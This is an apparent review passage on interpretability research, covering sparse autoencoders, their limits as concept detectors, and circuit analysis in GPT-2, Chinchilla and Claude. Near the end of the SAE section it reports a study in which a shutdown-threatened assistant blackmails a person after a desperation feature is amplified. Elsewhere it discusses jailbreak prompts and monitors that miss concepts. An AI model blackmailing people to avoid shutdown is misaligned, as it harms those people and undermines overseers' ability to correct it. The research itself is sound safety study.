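The network measures how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the stored point and that concept's direction. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart, so a concept with strength 1 adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the readings for its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 to the readings for the other two.

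| Concepts present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only concept 1 is present, the network can easily remove the interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This leaves 0.69 for concept 1 and zero for the others. But if concept 3 is also present, the highest reading belongs to concept 2, which is absent.

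This kind of mistake can happen only when at least two concepts are present at once. If each of the five is independently present 10% of the time, two or more occur together 8% of the time. If each is present 1% of the time, that falls to 0.1%. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that are rarely needed, and most concepts are irrelevant to most text.

Larger networks have room for far more directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. In the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma 3 27B's residual stream, a standard bound guarantees roughly 690,000 directions of which no two overlap by more than 0.1. Doubling the dimensions would square that number.

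None of this proves that real language models work this way, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks.

### How an SAE builds its dictionary

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers may be able to recover the list from many activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this in four steps.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation $x$ at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.
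2. For each dictionary item $i$, take a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, add a constant and set negative results to zero. The result, $f_i(x)$, is the item's activation.
3. Multiply each item's activation by its direction $d_i$ and add everything up, along with a constant $b$, to get a reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

4. Adjust the SAE's weights to reduce the average loss, and repeat:

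$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of items, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the second term left out $\|d_i\|$, the length of each direction, training could avoid the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction very long.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. When only concept 1 is present, the stored point equals direction 1 with strength 1, but it also equals the sum of the two neighbouring directions, each with strength 1.62. Both descriptions reconstruct the point perfectly. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $3.24\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct.

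The penalty also makes activations too small. If a single item of length 1 should have strength $a$, the activation $f$ that minimises the loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $a - \lambda/2$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead controlled sparsity directly by keeping only the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

The finished items (most papers call them "features" or "latents") are numbered but not named. Because there are thousands or millions of them, researchers use a language model to name them. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude text on which an item was active and asked it to explain what the item responds to. Claude then had to predict, from the explanation alone, how strongly the item would activate on 540 other tokens. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

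A label made this way describes what activates an item, but not how the item affects the model's output. To find that out, researchers use a method called steering. They fix the item's activation at a high or low value, put the changed activation back into the model and see what the model writes.

### From 4,096 items to 34 million

Several groups tried SAEs on language models at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came out a month before Bricken and colleagues' paper. Bricken and colleagues used a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations and studied one dictionary of 4,096 items in detail.

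One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone who studied only neurons would have missed the feature. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, contained an almost identical feature.

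One of the researchers also rated a sample of dictionary items and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median dictionary item scored 12, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This was one person's judgement, but the automatic scores agreed with it.

Bricken and colleagues measured how much the dictionary left out by running the model with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that its MLP layer normally provides. With a larger dictionary of 131,072 items, it kept 94.5%.

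In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 in June.

| Model | Items in the dictionary | Dead items | Live items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
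| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | "few" | – |

A dead item is one that never activates on a large sample of text. For Claude, the sample was 10 million tokens, so an item for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead even if it worked. Gao and colleagues changed the training procedure and had few dead items even in their largest dictionaries. This suggests that the 65% rate of dead items was mainly an engineering problem.

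Missing concepts are a more serious problem. Fewer than 300 items were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found items for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

Whether a concept had its own item depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training data. As a rough rule, a dictionary with a million live items was more likely than not to include a concept that made up at least one in a million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live items. A concept without its own item might still be represented by several items together. For example, items for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought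 that finding every item in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude had.

### Turning items up and down

The most famous feature in the Claude dictionaries responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

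A feature for errors in code was more informative. It activated on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on a division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues turned the feature up for a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they turned it down for a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug.

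Another feature responded to functions that add numbers. With this feature amplified, Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

These demonstrations are good evidence that the items affect what Claude writes in ways that match their labels. They are weaker evidence about what the items normally do, because they use activations several times the usual maximum, which never occur in ordinary use.

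Ablation stays closer to normal operation. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and switched off each active item in turn. The two items that did most to make "sad" more probable than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. That is a plausible intermediate step that an attribution map of the prompt couldn't have shown.

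### Splitting and absorption

The contents of a dictionary depend on its size. The smallest dictionary in Bricken and colleagues' study had one item for base64, a code that represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-item dictionary had three. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that the strings that activated it could be decoded into ordinary text. In dictionaries built for Claude, a single San Francisco item in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

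Bricken and colleagues were optimistic about this splitting. They suggested that a small dictionary summarises a larger one, so a researcher could start with broad items and then examine narrower ones. But no dictionary size is the right one. To remove San Francisco from Claude's activations, a researcher must switch off one item in the smallest dictionary but eleven in the largest, and may not find them all.

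Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for "elephant" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "animal" and a more specific one for "elephant". An SAE that uses a separate item for each direction incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single item that points along the sum reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours an elephant item that already includes "animal", and the animal item stays inactive on elephants.

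The animal item would look perfect in a list of its top examples, because every text there would be about animals, but a monitor that relied on it would miss elephants. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar gap in their Arabic item, which didn't activate on the common prefix "al-", although another Arabic item did activate on it. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, reduces absorption but doesn't solve the problem of missing concepts.

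### Simpler methods often did better

By early 2025, researchers had spent years improving SAEs without much evidence that the results were useful. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task unrelated to interpretability. They published their findings in March 2025, and the team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

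The study used Gemma 2 9B, an open model, with 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts were wrapped in jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked for something like its word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training set.

The standard tool for this task is a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number in the activation. Smith and colleagues expected a probe built on a few SAE items to work better on new jailbreaks, because with fewer weights it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

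| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the full activation | Nearly perfect, including on the new prompts |
| Best single SAE item | Much worse, and couldn't fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE items | Fitted the training prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Also clearly worse on the new prompts |

The last result is the most informative because the probe could use every number in the reconstruction. Its failure therefore suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

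Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE may have worked as intended and the probe may have combined many smaller concepts. But the probe is still the better tool for catching harmful prompts.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce or partly mislabelled training data. SAE probes occasionally did best on individual datasets, but combining them with ordinary methods didn't consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do well, and in *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

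Steering had a similar setback. Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced *AxBench*, a benchmark on which asking the model for a concept in the prompt worked better than turning up an SAE item. A few studies had reported successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each examined a single case and that the studies did not always compare SAEs with strong methods.

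All of these comparisons used concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. That is a fair way to test a monitoring tool, but it doesn't measure whether an SAE can find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

Another criticism concerns the scores that made SAEs look successful. As a check, Bricken and colleagues had already shuffled the weights of their small model, which removed everything it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of this SAE's items responded to single tokens, such as "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that the original items reflected more than the statistics of the text.

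*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) was less reassuring. It reported that automatic labelling gave SAEs similar scores on random and trained networks. The two findings are compatible, because an item that responds only to the word "file" is easy to label. A high score shows that someone can describe when an item activates, which is possible even if the network has learned nothing.

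Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 items, and counted a direction as found if some item had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

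When all directions were equally common, the type of autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest activations found 99.9% of them. Another popular type found three of 3,200, even though its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types then explained 71% of the variance, but the best found only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, and almost all of those were common ones.

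A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right items. The test may be harder than the task in a real model, whose concepts are unlikely to point in completely random directions. But its result fits what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude, where the concepts missing from the dictionary were the rare ones.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. They compared normal SAEs with three versions that kept one part at or near its random starting values. The first fixed the items' directions. The second fixed the weights that determine when an item activates. The third let the directions move during training, but kept their cosine similarity with the starting directions at 0.8 or higher.

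| Measure | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic labelling score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results may be less damaging than they look, because the "partly random" SAEs could still learn. A direction that moves to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was previously unrelated to it. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only 0.02. The third version, which came close to normal SAEs on reconstruction and labelling, could therefore learn quite a lot. The other two versions also had trainable parts.

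The experiment shows that the usual scores barely distinguish a normal dictionary from a badly handicapped one, so years of improvement on those scores may not mean much, though this doesn't imply that normal SAEs learn nothing. In the post about their probing work, Kantamneni and colleagues similarly warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on real tasks.

### Coffee, coffins and two items for green

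Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) instead repeated the main steps on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers.

The basic results held up when Ronge and colleagues tested them. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for sadness and for hypothetical statements also behaved as their labels suggested.

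Other items didn't fit their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also activated on "coffin". When researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". The item evidently represents the token "coff", which begins both "coffee" and "coffin". Its consistency is somewhat reassuring for research, but the wrong label would mislead anyone who relied on it to steer the model.

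Similar labels were no more reliable. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, with labels that mentioned, for example, café culture or drinks such as wine. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label, but the matching feature responded most strongly to its own ten in only two of the five cases. A feature in layer 15 that was supposedly about climate change activated on 97% of tokens.

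The effect of steering also depended heavily on its strength. When a feature for tennis was turned up slightly, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only at a stronger setting. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced "coffee" at strength 5 and "tea" at strength 6, and at strength 8 the model's grammar began to break down.

Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so they don't show how common such failures are. Some of the failures may also come from the language model that wrote the labels, or from dictionaries far smaller than the ones for Claude. But the researchers reasonably argue on safety grounds that if a few hours of browsing turn up failures like these, nobody should rely on an item without testing it first.

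Anthropic researchers have found the same weakness in newer models. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seem to be about green. The features come from a transcoder, which is related to the SAE and used for circuit tracing. Both were active when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, and the examples that activated them most strongly looked alike. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

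The feature that looked inactive turned out to deal with the codes programmers use for colours. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The researchers had found the difference between the two features by checking which later features each one was connected to.

They then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could pick out the item that affects the answer from groups of three to five lookalikes. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the top examples, and 0.355 with information about later connections and the tokens each item promotes. The first result is striking because labels are usually based on top examples, though the test covered only ten groups.

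### Finding what nobody was looking for

The best argument for SAEs is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a linear probe requires a concept and a set of labelled examples. An SAE learns its whole dictionary of features in one training run, and researchers can then see which features are active in a puzzling case.

In one example from Templeton and colleagues, Claude was asked to forget a word and answered that it had. One of the active features represented internal conflict, which the researchers say they might not have thought to look for. When they amplified it, Claude gave the word and wrote that it couldn't really forget things. They also built probes from the same few examples that had led them to their features, but they couldn't interpret any of the probes, and most failed to steer the model. Probes trained on thousands of examples, like DeepMind's,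 compete much better with sparse autoencoders, but researchers have to know what to collect examples of.

Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating unexplained failures. Their SAE probes had quickly revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect this sort of flaw.

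Anthropic researchers still used SAEs regularly in 2026. The June edition of *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers start from a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look at which items were active and use the interesting ones to search other conversations. But even a short conversation can activate items thousands of times, and many of the items concern grammar or particular words.

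Der, Kamath and Thompson tried to reduce this flood of features by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. In their example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. An ordinary SAE's strongest features were about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the conversation would want to know.

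They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which kind of SAE described the turn better, and it chose the averaged items 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the items alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged items and 95% with ordinary ones, which often preserve specific words. Both tests compared SAEs only with each other, so they don't show whether either kind finds more than a language model would by reading the conversation.

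Finding what caused a behaviour requires more than reading the examples for each item. Goel and colleagues studied a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. The researchers found several items related to desperation, all with similar examples, and turned up each one separately. Only one made the model blackmail the person. That item's connections to later items suggested acting on desperation, while the others were connected to items about discussing it.

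## Why is circuit analysis hard to extend beyond small tasks?

Circuit analysis traces the connections through which a model's components work together on a task. Researchers have explained one very small network almost completely, but only parts of a few narrow behaviours in large models. The tools run on large models, but each result covers a single prompt or a narrow task, takes a person hours to interpret, and may be only one of several explanations that fit.

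### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. This is ordinary addition except that the sum starts again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network quickly memorised its training examples, which were 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it suddenly began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

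The network had learned to add by rotation, as if on a clock with 113 hours. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers then combine the angle $\theta$ of the first number and the angle $\phi$ of the second with school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

Finally, each candidate answer $c$ gets a score of roughly

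$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights. Every cosine in this sum equals 1 at the correct answer. The network uses five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and one alone would leave near-ties. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. With all five at equal weight, the correct answer gets 5 and the wrong one 1.4.

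This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

Few explanations of a neural network are this complete. It helped that the task has an exact answer, that the researchers could test every possible input, and that the network performs no other task. Even so, the explanation doesn't cover every network that learns the task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two procedures, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza".

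Because Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could also measure how it developed during training. It formed gradually, starting well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still named grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) moved from toy networks to GPT-2 small, a real language model with 117 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gives the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of sentences of this kind. The average logit difference, which is the final score for the correct name minus the score for the other, was 3.56.

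To find the heads responsible, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces a head's output with a realistic one from another sentence. Setting the output to zero is a crude test, because later layers may depend on the head's usual output for reasons unrelated to names.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, and store the output of every head. No name occurs twice in this sentence, so nothing marks one of them as the answer.
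3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with the stored one.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls. Average over many sentences, then repeat for the next head.

A large fall means the head carried information about which name to choose. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which sends the replaced output to only one destination, such as the final scores or another group of heads, so they could work backwards from the answer.

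Three "name mover" heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Those four depend on heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. In effect, it finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences with random names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. However, the 26 heads don't do the task alone. The researchers left the MLP layers running during the test, and the model couldn't do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer.

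Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that repeating "Mary" would cause errors, since the model appears to rely on repetition. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They acknowledge that somebody could have found this weakness without the circuit.

### From 144 heads to 5,120

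*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first serious test of circuit analysis on a large model. It examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, answers multiple-choice questions. A small model would have been no use because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, when guessing gives 25%. The large one chose correctly 68% of the time.

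The existing tools worked, identifying just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter's score. Patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and copy it, much like GPT-2's name movers.

It was harder to explain how these heads find the right letter. They seemed to use a representation of "the nth item in a list", which worked for the labels A to D. But this representation only partly explained the heads' behaviour when Lieberum and colleagues used random letters as labels. They also did not study how the model works out which answer is true, which is presumably the larger part of the computation.

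Other researchers automated the search for components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections between its parts, far too many for anyone to examine by hand. A program called ACDC, from 2023, tests connections by intervention and prunes those that matter little. Later methods save time by estimating the effect of a patch from the gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

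where $m$ is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, and $a$ is the activation. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, point out that such programs locate a circuit but leave people to work out what its parts do.

### Circuit tracing

A whole attention head or MLP layer does many unrelated things in different texts, so a circuit built from such parts is hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's six-step method for tracing much smaller parts.

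1. Train a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, using a large dictionary of features that are mostly inactive. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

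Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations in layer $\ell'$, and $W_{dec}$ contains the decoder weights, which determine what each feature adds to the predicted output.

2. Put these predictions in place of the MLP layers. This gives a replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, add an error term wherever a prediction differs from the real MLP output, and reuse the attention weights from the original run. The replacement now produces exactly the original output on this prompt.
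4. Draw a graph of influences, called an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. An arrow from $s$ to $t$ has the strength $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, the activation of the source times the weight of the direct routes between the two.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.
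6. Group similar features by hand, form a hypothesis, and test it by changing those features in the original model.

Without the corrections in step 3, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the replacement built from it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher.

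Pruning a graph makes it easier to read, but the pruned graph explains less. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for this trade-off on one prompt about an acronym, including a completeness score, which is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

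### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a dictionary of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

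The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for naming a capital, promoted "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin", which were weaker evidence for memorisation.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led Claude to give an answer that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This last result is the most convincing, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain it.

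Other graphs showed steps that were harder to guess. For 36 + 59, one path in Claude estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out that it ends in 5. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. In a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the line that ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

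Anthropic has open-sourced circuit-tracing tools, and researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

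### What the graphs leave out

Error terms are one reason for the failures. In one test, a user asked Claude for malware in deliberately garbled text, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

A second gap comes from reusing the original attention weights. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". An induction head will attend to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the text led to "Sally" in the output, not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this case.

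The replacement model may also reach the right output through steps the original model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to a feature in both models and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model.

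Later work has begun to explain attention too. In the November 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues broke attention down into interactions between features at the two positions involved. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

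A feature for correct answers was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, so the model still had information about which option was correct. But the attention heads that normally attend to that option no longer did so reliably. Goel and colleagues traced this to a feature that is active when Claude refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. Turning that feature down restored accuracy to 93%.

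The score of 48.1% is about what guessing would give. This fits better with Goel and colleagues' finding that attention to the two options had become muddled than with Claude deliberately giving wrong answers, since a model that did so consistently would score close to zero.

The account also has gaps. The refusal feature lowers attention to text that activates a feature for harm, so suppressing the harm feature on the correct option should have restored accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Some of the interaction involved error terms.

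### One prompt and one hour at a time

An attribution graph describes one prompt. The Dallas graph doesn't show what happens with Oakland, so Lindsey and colleagues had to draw another. In principle, the replacement model's weights contain connections that hold for every prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have strong connections even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues mostly found these weights hard to understand, although they could make sense of them for two-digit addition by restricting the analysis to the relevant features.

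Comparing graphs is difficult too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different features, and somebody has to notice that they match.

Interpreting a circuit graph takes time because, even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes but needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, plus time for the interventions. At that rate, analysing 1,000 prompts would take a full-time researcher roughly six months to a year.

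### Backup heads and rival circuits

More hours would not solve every problem, because a model can compensate when some of its heads are switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three of GPT-2's name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which don't normally copy the name to the output, took over. Someone who relied on ablation alone might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. Path patching had revealed their role because it measures a head's direct effect without letting other heads react.

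Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

A related problem is that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

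In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found something similar in three real language models with one to two billion parameters. Each question had two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the first step. This often made the model rank the first step's answer (here "Simba") above the final answer ("Scar").

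Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The full group had changed the preferred answer for 28 question-and-model pairs. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. These subsets are not complete circuits, but the finding makes it hard to call any one group of neurons "the" cause of an answer.

The conclusion can also depend on the kind of ablation. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they probably supplied something the task needs in general rather than helping to recall specific capitals.

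*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices affect automated circuit discovery. Mahale tried thousands of combinations of settings, all from published implementations, on the name task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might give a regulator, saying which layers matter most and how many components take part. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

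These two figures probably overstate the disagreement, because the circuits had anywhere from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. A fairer method is to compare only circuits of equal size, and only by whether early, middle or late layers matter most. The answers still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for randomly drawn circuits. That is not much better than chance for such a simple question, although Mahale studied only one model and one task.

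### When is a circuit complete?

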